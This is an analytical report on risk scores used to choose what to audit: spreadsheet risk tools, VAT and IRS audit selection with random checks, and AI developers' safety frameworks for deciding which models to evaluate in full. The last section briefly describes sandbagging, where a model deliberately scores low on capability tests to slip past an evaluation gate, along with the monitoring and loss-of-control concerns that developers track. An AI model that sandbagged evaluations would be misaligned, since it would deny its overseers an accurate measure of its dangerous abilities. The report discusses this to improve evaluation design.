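Most measures have three bands, worth 30%, 60% and 100% of the measure's marks. For example, a file with a few formulas gets 30%, one with at least ten gets 60%, and one with 100 or more gets 100%. A count of zero earns no marks. Some measures are yes or no instead. The tool recommends an audit if the overall score is 50% or more, and also recommends monitoring and backups if it is 75% or more. Organisations can change the weights and thresholds.

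The tool also calculates a relative score, which compares the file with the others in the organisation's database instead of using fixed thresholds. On measures such as money or size, files in the top quarter get 100% and files in the bottom half get 30%.

Shubbak and Thorne tested the tool on 690 financial spreadsheets from EUSES, a collection that researchers use for experiments. The tool took an average of 3.4 seconds per file. The fixed-threshold scores ran from 21.3% to 62.1% and averaged 30.5%. Shubbak and Thorne hadn't created the files and couldn't tell who used them or for what, so they used default values for most of the answers about importance and use. The differences in score therefore came mainly from complexity and money. Shubbak and Thorne did not compare the scores with known errors, so the test didn't show whether the tool picks the right files.

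They presented one file as a success. It had only 360 cells and a complexity score of 33.7%, but it contained about $469 million, and its relative score of 50.5% was just enough for an audit. The money contributed little to that score, because money has only 5 of the 38 weight points. Even the top mark, which every file in the top quarter for money gets, adds only about 13 percentage points. On the published weights, default answers about how people used the file added more, about 16 points. The fixed thresholds are cruder still, because any sum of £10,000 or more gets 100%. Spreadsheets A, B and C would all get the same mark for money, although their potential losses differ by a factor of up to 100.

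The money mark is also fragile, because by default the tool looks for the largest number in a cell formatted as currency. When Shubbak and Thorne changed the format to "general", a file's importance score fell from 53% to 20%. The score is the average of three marks, and a file with no known role in decisions or security gets 30% on each of those two measures. A top mark for money brings the average to 53%, and a zero brings it to 20%. The same change would cut the $469 million file's overall score to about 37%, too low for an audit. An employee could change the format by accident, or deliberately to hide something.

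Averaging lets high marks on one factor make up for low marks on another, and better thresholds wouldn't solve this. A large, complicated workbook that many people use and share could score 68% and qualify for an audit even if it involved no money and had no role in decisions or security, so that an error in it would have almost no impact. A small, simple spreadsheet with fewer than ten formulas and no advanced features would score 49.7% and miss the audit, even if it held sensitive data and one person opened it occasionally to support a decision about £469 million. Multiplying impact by an estimate of likelihood would avoid the first result, since an impact near zero would bring the score close to zero.

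The measures also leave out much of what Butler asked about. The tool counts cells and formulas but doesn't record whether anyone tested the spreadsheet or wrote a specification. An optional setting lowers the complexity grade by 5% if the file contains comments, regardless of their content, which gives the false comfort Butler warned about.

Shubbak and Thorne also found that the large sums of money in their sample were in spreadsheets of under 2,500 cells, and they found no monetary values in the largest spreadsheets. If larger files are more likely to contain errors, then likelihood and impact are negatively correlated in this sample, which is the situation that worried Cox. But the tool may have missed monetary values in cells that weren't formatted as currency.

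### Whether spreadsheet metrics predict faults

The Risk Calculator's complexity score assumes that complicated files contain more errors. For a long time, researchers proposed measures of complexity without testing this assumption. *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models* (2008) states that its metrics had not been validated in practice. *A Conceptual Model for Measuring the Complexity of Spreadsheets* (2017) describes another set, which researchers checked against experts' opinions of how understandable a formula was, not against whether it was correct.

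Koch, Schekotihin and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Spreadsheet Smells for Improved Fault Prediction*, tested 19 warning signs, such as long chains of calculation and references to empty cells, on spreadsheets with known faults. In one set, from the energy company Enron, 2.9% of the 16,790 formulas were faulty. The researchers compared several ways of combining the signs. In the table, the detection rate is the share of faulty formulas each method flagged, and the hit rate is the share of flagged formulas that were faulty. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

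| How the signs were combined | Detection rate | Hit rate | Share of all formulas flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if most signs are present | 0% | – | 0% |
| Flag if any sign is present | 65% | 3% | About 63% |
| Weighted sum, with weights learned from examples | 83% | 15% | About 16% |
| AdaBoost, a combination of small decision trees | 95% | 30% | About 9% |

Requiring a majority of the signs amounts to adding them up with equal weights and setting a high threshold. This found nothing, because no fault showed most of the signs. Flagging a formula for any single sign works like taking the maximum, and its hit rate of 3% was about the same as picking formulas at random. The learned weights did far better, and the decision trees did better still, probably because they can treat a sign as suspicious only in combination with others. On a second set of spreadsheets, by engineering students,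 AdaBoost found 71% of the faults, again with a hit rate of about 30%.

In *Metric-based Fault Prediction for Spreadsheets*, Koch, Schekotihin and colleagues (2019) expanded the list to 64 metrics and added 576 EUSES files, each with one fault planted by researchers. Single metrics often caught over 80% of faults but usually had hit rates below 10%. The best overall method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its F1 score, which combines detection rate and hit rate and reaches 1 only if both are perfect, was 0.98 on the Enron files, 0.77 on the students' files and 0.61 on the planted faults, of which it found roughly half.

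The 0.98 is probably too optimistic for an unfamiliar spreadsheet. The researchers split the formulas at random into training and test groups. The Enron set had hundreds of faulty formulas but only 31 distinct faults, because people had copied the same mistake into many cells. Copies of one mistake could therefore end up in both groups, which would make the test easier than detecting faults that weren't in the training data.

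The most useful metrics also varied between collections. This is a reason not to rely on fixed weights like the Risk Calculator's defaults, which Shubbak and Thorne set without data on errors. To choose better weights, an organisation would need a collection of its own spreadsheets with known faults, which it can build only by inspecting files in full.

Inspectors may also need an explanation of the score. In *Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2023) showed 120 people a spreadsheet in which software had flagged three faulty formulas. Some saw only a suspicion score, such as 81%, while others also got an explanation. Well-written explanations helped people understand what was wrong and made them trust the software more. But every flagged formula was faulty, so the study couldn't show whether a good explanation would also persuade people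 to believe a false alarm.

Every spreadsheet that Koch and colleagues used had at least one fault, so their studies could test which formula an inspector should check, but not which file to open. They did find that the Enron worksheets with faults tended to be larger and more complex than those without. That supports counting cells and formulas, although a large worksheet also has more places for a fault to occur. They didn't measure how much money each fault cost. To test a score for whole files, researchers would have to inspect files with both low and high scores and record the losses they found in each.

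## How well risk scores found errors in tax audits

Customs nearly ran such a test on VAT-registered businesses, or traders, because its officers visited traders with low scores as well as high ones. *Improving VAT Assurance* (1999), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the results for each group of traders. The scores rated whole businesses, not single spreadsheets, but Customs produced them at about the time it was developing SpACE.

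### How Customs scored traders

About 1.6 million traders had registered for VAT. Twice a year, Customs' software analysed 29 items of data about each one, including turnover, line of business and the history of earlier visits. It converted the risk into points and sorted most traders into five groups: low, medium, high and exceptional risk, plus newly registered traders, about whom Customs knew little. Within each group, traders ranked higher if they had more points or had gone longer without a visit. The 1,800 or so largest businesses were not in the system because Customs supervised them separately.

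The points were a risk score and the groups resembled tiers, but a trader's group didn't determine whether an officer would visit. Local offices used their own knowledge to choose traders from the lists. In 1998–99 they made about 146,000 of these visits, which averaged 12 hours each, including travel and office work.

### What the visits found

The table shows the results for 1998–99. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

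| Group | Traders | Share visited | Visits that found extra tax | Average extra tax per visit | Average per successful visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 720,000 | 3% | 32.7% | £1,882 | £5,800 |
| Medium risk | 159,000 | 9% | 41.9% | £4,054 | £9,700 |
| Newly registered | 507,000 | 10% | 44.0% | £4,094 | £9,300 |
| High risk | 180,000 | 23% | 48.5% | £4,916 | £10,100 |
| Exceptional risk | 37,000 | 41% | 61.7% | £13,402 | £21,700 |

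The score was much better at predicting how much extra tax a visit would find than whether it would find any. A visit to an exceptional-risk trader was about twice as likely to find extra tax as a visit to a low-risk trader, but it brought in seven times as much. Exceptional-risk traders received 10% of the visits and accounted for about 14% of the successful visits and 28% of the extra tax.

One likely reason is that the 29 items included turnover, and the same percentage error costs more tax in a larger business. Sorting by turnover alone might have separated the amounts almost as well, but the National Audit Office reported no such comparison. Whether a score reflects the impact of errors or their likelihood hardly matters to a tax authority, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to use the method where impact is harder to measure than a company's sales.

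The score made little difference in the middle of the range. Hit rates for the medium-risk, newly registered and high-risk groups were within seven percentage points of each other, and average yields were within £900. Visits to new traders did about as well as visits to medium-risk traders, although Customs had much less information about the new traders.

A third of low-risk visits found extra tax, so "low risk" didn't mean that an error was unlikely. Many of these errors may have been trivial. Trainee officers, who practised on simple, low-risk businesses, found errors on 37% of their visits but errors of more than £500 on only 16%, according to national records. The average low-risk visit still probably brought in more than it cost. It brought in £1,882, while the average audit cost roughly £740 in staff spending, based on £132.6 million for about 180,000 audits of all kinds.

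The results also depended on where Customs drew the boundaries between risk groups. In 1997–98, the average exceptional-risk visit brought in £17,280, ten times as much as a low-risk visit. In December 1997, Customs redrew the boundaries and added about 20,000 traders to the exceptional-risk group. The group's average yield then fell by more than a fifth, probably in part because the added traders were less risky than those already in it.

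Customs wanted its offices to visit 75% of exceptional-risk traders and 37.5% of high-risk ones, but they visited far fewer. At the average yields in the table, moving 1,000 visits from the low-risk group to the exceptional-risk group would have brought in another £11.5 million. The real gain would probably have been smaller. Officers had presumably started with the most suspicious exceptional-risk traders, so the next 1,000 visits would have yielded less than the average. Local offices also said that riskier traders took longer to audit. The National Audit Office recommended that Customs test the effect of such a shift.

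The same caution applies to the low-risk group. If its 720,000 traders had owed an average of £1,882, they would have owed £1.36 billion in total, nearly three times as much as the exceptional group. But officers visited only 3% of them and tried to pick the ones that looked wrong, so the other 97% probably owed less on average. The visits couldn't show how much less.

### The 3% random check

From April 1998, each local office had a team of experienced staff who read the files of traders near the top of the computer-scored lists and passed on only those who seemed likely to have made errors. Customs called this sifting. Many officers had previously chosen their own visits, and managers had judged them by what they found. To test the teams' judgement, Customs told each office to audit a random 3% of the traders that its team had assessed as compliant.

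Offices in Coventry, Edinburgh and Luton tried the new system in 1997. They completed 3,742 audits but only 90 random checks, far below 3%. Customs decided that 90 were too few to show whether sifting worked. The National Audit Office didn't report what the checks found, but even a perfect result would have left considerable doubt.

Suppose none of the 90 traders had an error. If a share *p* of the traders passed over had errors, the chance of 90 clean checks would be (1 − *p*)^90. Statisticians often reject values of *p* that would make the result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^90 equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3.3%, so 90 clean checks are compatible with errors in about 3,300 of every 100,000 traders passed over.

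A shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which puts the highest plausible error rate after *n* checks with no errors at about 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, when *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the three trial offices had done 30 checks each, none of them could have ruled out a rate of 9% among its own traders.

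A perfect result was unlikely because visits to low-risk traders often found extra tax. If 30 of the 90 checks had found some, the true rate could plausibly have been from 24% to 44%. The trial offices found extra tax on 45.5% of their visits overall, so sifting might have nearly doubled the hit rate or made almost no difference.

Small random samples are even worse at measuring rare, expensive errors. Suppose one in every 200 traders passed over was hiding an error of £1 million. The average loss would be £5,000 per trader passed over, slightly more than the £4,863 that the trial offices' average visit brought in. Yet 90 random checks would have a 64% chance of missing every trader with such an error.

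With enough random checks, Customs could also have explained changes in its hit rate, the share of all visits that found extra tax. The rate rose from 40.5% in 1997–98 to 44.7% in 1998–99, when every office began sifting. Better selection might have caused the rise, but the National Audit Office pointed out that traders might instead have become less compliant. If the hit rate rises for chosen visits but stays the same for random ones, better selection is the more likely cause.

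Customs later ran a yearly programme of visits to traders chosen at random from the whole VAT population, according to the National Audit Office's report on 2003–04. That year it also visited many more low-risk traders, partly to find risky ones that the score had missed. The extra tax from low-risk traders rose from £14.8 million to £38.4 million, while the amount from exceptional-risk traders fell from £337.2 million to £271.2 million. But Customs had no figures on how many traders it had moved to a higher-risk group as a result, so it didn't know how many of the score's mistakes the visits had corrected. Officers' informal impressions from visits didn't routinely reach the teams that assessed risk.

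Officers in Wales suspected that fast-growing companies were outgrowing their accounting systems, so they visited 30 and found extra tax at 15, worth £193,188 in total. The region thought this was a low return and moved its staff to other work. But the return was about £6,400 per company visited, higher than the average of roughly £5,500 per visit across all traders that Customs' figures for 2003–04 imply. The region had no comparison group of similar companies that weren't growing fast, so it couldn't tell whether growth was a warning sign.

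### What the spreadsheet audits found

There is much less evidence about how well SpACE selected spreadsheets, because Customs published no results for files that did not pass its gates. Six of the first seven spreadsheets from the 1999 campaign had significant errors, as Pryor (2002) also noted, but this is weak evidence about the selection. In Panko's table of audits from 1997 onwards, about 91% of the other 47 spreadsheets also had errors, and those were not chosen with the Customs method. The sample is also very small, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about half to nearly all.

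In the later survey of SpACE users, only 12% to 16% of audits produced extra tax. Price didn't state the number of audits, but it equals the total hours divided by the average hours per audit. The last column is that number multiplied by the share of audits that produced extra tax.

| January to June | Total hours | Average hours per audit | Number of audits | Share producing extra tax | Audits producing extra tax |
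|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2,118 | 34.7 | 61 | 13% | 8 |
| 2004 | 1,202 | 21.5 | 56 | 16% | 9 |
| 2005 | 1,320 | 38.8 | 34 | 12% | 4 |
| All three | 4,640 | 31.7 (mean of the three years) | 151 | 14% | 21 |

The differences between years mean little with so few successes. One more success in 2005 would have raised that year's share from 12% to 15%. Over the three periods, staff spent about 221 hours, or six working weeks, for each audit that produced extra tax. Some of the other audits may have found errors that didn't affect the tax, but HMRC's systems didn't record those.

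Every error that changed the tax had led the business to pay too little. Accidental errors should sometimes make a business overpay, and officers on ordinary VAT visits in 1998–99 did find £452 million in overpayments, alongside £1,445 million in underpayments. Businesses may be quicker to notice spreadsheet errors that cost them money, or some of the errors may have been deliberate.

The 86% from 1999 is a share of spreadsheets, while the 14% from 2003–05 is a share of audits, which covered about five workbooks each. This makes the gap even harder to explain, because an audit of five workbooks has five chances to find an error. If errors occurred independently across workbooks, the 14% would mean that only about 3% of workbooks had an error that changed the tax.

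The gap most likely arose because the spreadsheets themselves were different. The seven were the first in a new campaign, and auditors may have picked them because they looked especially bad, while the survey covered the routine work of a whole unit. An earlier set of Customs audits supports this explanation. Powell and colleagues report that those audits found extra tax in 10.7% of 273 small-business returns, close to the later figure, and that the auditors of the seven spreadsheets followed the same procedure. A difference in what counted as an error probably doesn't explain the gap, because the 1999 figure, like the survey's, included only errors that required more tax, according to a note to Panko's table.

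These figures don't show whether the gates improved the hit rate. Customs would have needed to audit spreadsheets chosen at random to find out. If 14% of those audits had also produced extra tax, the selection would have been no better than chance, and if only 2% had, it would have raised the hit rate sevenfold. Butler wrote that officers had used the method "with some success" but offered no such comparison. At 31.7 hours each, 50 random audits would have taken 1,585 hours, slightly more than the surveyed staff spent on all their spreadsheet audits in an average half-year. At a rate of 2%, only one of those 50 audits would have been expected to produce extra tax.

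### The selective labels problem

Researchers call this gap in the evidence the selective labels problem. A label is the true outcome for an item, such as whether a trader has underpaid. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the problem arises when the data for judging a new way of making decisions come from the old way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have come to court if released. Software that predicts missed court dates therefore has to learn from the people judges released.

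A tax office knows the outcomes only for the traders its officers chose to audit. Let *Y\** be 1 if a trader has made an error and 0 if not, and let *Z* be 1 if an officer audits the trader and 0 if not. The office's records then contain only *Y* = *Z* × *Y\**. A zero in the records may mean that an officer audited the trader and found no error, or that no officer audited the trader.

Leaving out the traders whom nobody audited doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a town has 1,000 cafés that look identical in the tax office's data. Officers have heard rumours about 100 of them, and 60 of those 100 have made errors. Of the other 900, 90 have made errors. The officers audit the 100 and record a hit rate of 60%. A risk score trained on these audits will give every café a 60% likelihood of error, when the true figure is 15%. If the office then uses the score instead of its officers to choose cafés,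 it will lose the information in the rumours, and its hit rate will drop to about 15%.

At least 60 of the 1,000 cafés have made errors and at least 40 haven't, so the audits alone show only that the error rate is between 6% and 96%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with cases like this, in which decision-makers know things that aren't in the data. Researchers can often only narrow the answer to a range. To get a single figure, they need to assume that, among items with the same recorded data, the choice of which to inspect is unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of item had some chance of inspection. The café officers broke the first assumption by acting on rumours, and an office that never visits a certain kind of trader breaks the second.

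Choosing at random makes both assumptions true. If the office audited 90 of the 900 other cafés at random, it would find about nine errors. That suggests about 90 errors among the 900, and so about 150 in the whole town. Similarly, a company that fully tests only the AI models it already suspects can't learn from those tests how often the others would fail.

Customs' score could also have reinforced its own mistakes, because it used the history of earlier visits. A dishonest trader who had never been audited would have no bad results on file, so would be less likely to be audited. In its later report, the National Audit Office raised a related concern about traders not yet assessed for risk, who had at one point made up almost 20% of the VAT population. Customs responded by contacting new traders to collect the missing data. In a year, it cut the number who had spent more than 12 months in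 the newly registered group from 355,000 to 138,000.

### Random audits at the US Internal Revenue Service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, avoids much of this problem by running two kinds of audit. Most audits target people who seem likely to owe more tax. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS's National Research Program also selects about 15,000 tax returns a year at random and examines them almost line by line. The IRS uses these random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid across the country and to build the risk score that helps select targeted audits. It doesn't train that score on the results of the targeted audits, so earlier decisions about whom to suspect don't carry over into it.

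Critics say random audits burden honest taxpayers and don't use what the IRS already knows about where people cheat. The IRS has been doing fewer of them and has been under pressure to cut the number further. Henderson and colleagues therefore studied whether a single set of audits could both bring in money and measure unpaid tax. They took random audits from 2006 to 2014, with 500 items of data for each return, and treated them as the whole population. Because they knew the result for every return, they could simulate different ways of choosing audits and see what each would have missed, which they couldn't have done with targeted audits.

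The simplest method tested always audited the returns with the highest predicted yield. It brought in a lot of money, but its estimates of the average amount owed were badly biased because it provided little information about the returns it didn't audit. Choosing even a small share of the audits at random greatly reduced the bias, but wasn't guaranteed to eliminate it. Another method prioritized returns whose yield was hard to predict, to learn more from them. It audited more people with high incomes but didn't bring in more money.

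The proposed method makes a return's chance of an audit depend on its predicted yield. It can select the highest-scoring returns automatically. It sorts the rest into bands by score and draws more often from the higher bands, while still taking some returns from the lower ones. The IRS would know each return's chance of selection, so it could correct for the uneven sampling by giving more weight to returns that were unlikely to be picked.

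Suppose 1,000 high-scoring returns each have a 50% chance of an audit, and 9,000 low-scoring returns each have a 1% chance. The IRS audits 500 high-scoring returns and finds an average of $2,000 in unpaid tax. It also audits 90 low-scoring returns and finds an average of $100. The average over all 590 audits is $1,710, which is far too high an estimate for all 10,000 returns. To correct it, the IRS counts each audited high-scoring return twice and each audited low-scoring return 100 times. The estimated total is $2 million plus $900,000, or $2.9 million, which is $290 per return.

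In the simulations, this method brought in about as much money as the others, and its estimates were right on average but varied more from one sample to the next. In the example, a single low-scoring return with an unexpected $10,000 error would add $1 million to the estimated total. The IRS could reduce this variation by giving low-scoring returns a higher chance of selection, but it would then audit more people who owed nothing.

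Choosing returns at random doesn't help with errors that auditors miss. *Tax Gap*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the IRS adjusts its estimates for these errors. For tax years 2014 to 2016, the adjustment raised the estimate of individuals' unreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. This implies that even these detailed audits found only about half of the missing money. GAO also found that the IRS hadn't analysed why the adjustment was so large.

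A random sample may also contain too few members of a small but important group. The IRS divides taxpayers by income and the tax credits they claim, and samples each class separately, but officials told GAO in December 2025 that the programme had little data on people with incomes above $5 million, whose errors could be very large. The IRS has started using AI models to help choose the sample, which could make it more efficient, but the estimates will stay unbiased only if every return keeps a known chance of selection.

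The IRS now has fewer people to carry out audits of either kind. It started 30% fewer audits of individual returns in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2024, and its revenue from audits fell from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*. Staff cuts make random audits harder to defend, because each one takes an examiner away from a return that would probably bring in more money. They also make a reliable risk score more valuable. GAO has recommended that the IRS plan how to evaluate the models it uses to select wealthy people's returns.

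## How AI developers decide which models to evaluate in full

AI developers choose which of their own models to evaluate in full, whereas a tax authority chooses which businesses to audit. Many developers explain their approach in a safety framework, a public document on how the company will keep its models from contributing to disasters such as a biological attack. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to produce one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks published by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that nine covered how often the developer evaluates its models, and only seven covered efforts to draw out a model's full abilities.

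### A scorecard for use, capability and autonomy

NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also develops AI models, has the framework closest to a scorecard. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary assessment that NVIDIA carries out while designing a product. The assessment rates the model from 1 to 5 on each of intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The overall score is the highest of the three ratings.

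| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | What NVIDIA requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment | Object detection, translation | Responds to requests | Engineers document test results |
| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education | Text generation, speech synthesis | Agent with predictable behaviour | Engineers document test results |
| 3 | Healthcare, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Agent with less predictable behaviour | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
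| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment, approved by the head of the business unit |
| 5 | – | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no approval from the user | Detailed assessment, approved by an independent committee |

For example, software that recognises goods on shop shelves scores 1, while software that recognises surgical instruments scores 3 because a mistake could injure a patient. The shop software would score 5 if it could act on what it recognised without anyone's approval.

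Using the highest rating avoids a flaw in the Risk Calculator, where a low mark on one factor can hide a high mark on another. But it also gives very different products the same score. The autonomous shop software scores the same as a general-purpose model that might help with a cyberattack, so a committee can't tell from the scores which to examine first.

NVIDIA gives a model with "undefined capabilities" the top score of 5 because nobody can list in advance what it might do, whereas Shubbak and Thorne's tool used default values when they didn't know how people used a spreadsheet. Ordinary safeguards don't lower NVIDIA's score, but a 5 can become a 4 if NVIDIA tests the model under well-defined conditions and then uses technical controls to keep it within them.

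Simkin and colleagues admit that such a simple method has "known challenges around reliability", though they consider it a better guide to risk than training compute. They don't list the challenges, but one seems to be that assessors can give the same model different capability ratings. A chatbot scores 2 for generating text, but its many abilities score 4 if the assessor considers them "distinct" and 5 if "undefined". One assessor might send the chatbot to a business leader and another to the committee. A third, who thought of it only as a text generator, wouldn't ask for a detailed assessment.

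In the detailed assessment, staff examine the model's design and development and give each hazard its own score:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. The other four factors each score 0.5, 1 or 2. Harm scores 2 for duration if it is permanent and 2 for speed if it is instantaneous. A fault scores 2 on one of the remaining factors if it is hidden and 2 on the other if it is random. The lowest possible score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

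In one example, a model's disinformation risk score falls from 49 to 5 after engineers block toxic prompts, limit the rate of use and watermark the output. But the published values can't produce a score of 49, because the two highest possible scores are 64 and 48. The example may be only a placeholder, but readers can't use it to check the method.

A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't account for how many people a hazard would harm. If the other factors are equal, a permanent injury to one person scores the same as permanent injuries to a million. The frequency ranks also have the weakness Krisper described, because a high probability counts only four times as much as a very low one, when the true ratio could be in the thousands. Simkin and colleagues argue that exact scores matter less than how risks compare across models, but compressed ranks can make those comparisons wrong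 too.

When the framework took effect in August 2025, NVIDIA wasn't developing any frontier models, which it defined as general-purpose models more capable than any in existence. It planned to add stress tests for such models, based on extreme but plausible scenarios, because a catalogue of known hazards might not cover new abilities.

### General benchmarks as the first gate

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, Microsoft first checks a model's test results rather than a description of the product. The tests are benchmarks for six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering. They don't directly measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but Microsoft treats them as leading indicators, on the theory that a model needs strong general abilities before it can do that.

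The check applies to any model covered by the frontier AI laws of the European Union, California or New York. It also applies when Microsoft fine-tunes its own or another company's model using more than a third of the compute used to train the base model. If another company hasn't disclosed its model's training compute, Microsoft sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Microsoft runs the benchmarks during and after initial training, after later training, and before release. It then repeats them at least every six months, because new tools and further training can make a model more capable.

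Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every good model passes can't distinguish between them. It therefore has to replace benchmarks as models improve, which makes a fixed pass mark hard to keep. Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment, but Microsoft's framework doesn't set a score that defines that phrase.

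In the deeper assessment, testers attack the model, fine-tune it for the dangerous task and give it tools that might help. They then rate its risk as low, medium, high or critical in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Microsoft also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it is still researching how to test for them and has set no thresholds. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on release.

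The one-third rule covers only Microsoft's own fine-tuning, not its customers', and its threshold is high. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuning would trigger a check only if it used more than 10^25 FLOP. That may be a sensible cut-off for finding new general abilities, but fine-tuning can also bring out harmful behaviour, and the amount of computing is a poor guide to whether it will. Microsoft partly covers this with a second rule, under which a deployed model that has already had a deeper assessment needs another after significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous ability, regardless of the amount of computing.

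METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. It also begins with inexpensive benchmarks, but the developer has to fill in exact score thresholds. A model can skip the full evaluation only if it scores below the threshold on every general benchmark and every benchmark related to a specific danger, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

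METR lists reference scores to help developers set the marks. On a benchmark about biology laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and its older GPT-4o scored 20%. METR recommends marks well below all these scores, so a developer might choose 12%. A model that reached 12% would need a full evaluation even if all its other scores were low. This is stricter than averaging the scores, but it causes more false alarms.

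After the first full evaluation, the developer must run another at least every six months, and whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last model it fully evaluated. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. Suppose a developer fully evaluates a model with one unit of effective compute, then releases models with three units and nine. The three-unit model doesn't trigger an evaluation, but the nine-unit model does, because it has nine times the effective compute of the last fully evaluated model. If the rule compared each model with the previous release, a developer could triple its effective compute every time and never reach the fourfold threshold.

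The template suggests setting the general marks below the best models of early 2024, so most new general-purpose models would probably exceed them by now. A developer that keeps such marks will fully evaluate almost everything, and the first gate will save little work. Raising the marks would save work but let a larger number of dangerous models skip full evaluation.

### Lighter checks for updated and smaller models

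Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company and uses lighter checks afterwards. Testers look for signs that the model is approaching levels of ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They set alert thresholds slightly below those levels, so that a model is unlikely to reach them unnoticed before the next full assessment.

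Later versions get a less extensive check after each round of further training. Staff consider where the version came from, its size, the types of data it handles and its benchmark scores. They may also rerun short versions of the danger tests. A new full assessment is necessary only if the version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Like METR, Google DeepMind compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, so several small improvements can together trigger a new full assessment.

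The framework counts two versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. It counts a model as frontier if its general abilities approach or exceed those of Google's other models. A model could therefore stop counting as frontier because Google had built a better one, even though the older model was just as dangerous as before. Google DeepMind may use the check that needs fewer resources to decide whether models outside the frontier need a full assessment, but it doesn't promise to.

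OpenAI has made similar decisions about individual models. When it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI may not have skipped any tests, but without a card, outsiders couldn't see which ones it had run. Size alone didn't determine which models got a system card, since the one OpenAI published for o3 that month also covered the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI's internal safety group had reviewed the results for both models and judged that neither reached the company's "High" risk threshold.

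OpenAI's later decision not to run its most advanced biology tests on Luna was easier to judge, because the company cited Luna's weak results on less advanced tests. Under METR's template, a developer can sometimes make a similar argument and conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it is less capable overall than a model that has already been fully evaluated. The argument is weaker if the less capable model has had specialist training, so METR makes training on biological data a separate trigger.

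### Frequent tests and periodic reviews

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines automated tests, which are meant to keep up with releases, with occasional "deep dives" by experts. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, advances in reasoning had made it possible to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A model could therefore become much more capable without much more training compute, which is a reason not to use training compute as the only trigger for a full evaluation.

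The deep dives help OpenAI check whether its automated tests give the right answers. They would also work as random checks if OpenAI picked some of the models for them at random from those the tests had cleared.

A model might also do worse on a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. This is especially dangerous at the first gate, because a low score there can end the assessment. OpenAI suggests finding a way to test that overcomes the problem, or assuming the highest score the model might plausibly have achieved.

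The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews the results. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or adding protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

OpenAI followed these steps with Astra in August 2026. A few days of internal tests showed large gains in hacking ability, and experts assessed the results. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out the "Critical" level, the highest in its framework. OpenAI then ran more evaluations, and its *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that the model met that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

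OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company extended its monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools once it suspected that the model had reached the Critical level, without waiting for the final result. The company also said it would revise its framework. A gate should treat an uncertain result as a reason for more testing, but Astra was OpenAI's flagship and would surely have been tested extensively anyway. A small or specialised model that nobody expected to be dangerous would be a harder test of the system.

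Anthropic relies more on a schedule. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, requires a Risk Report on all the company's public models every three to six months. The report must include evaluations of each model's abilities and behaviour, so no public model is screened out beforehand. It also covers models used only inside the company if they could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

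Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate.

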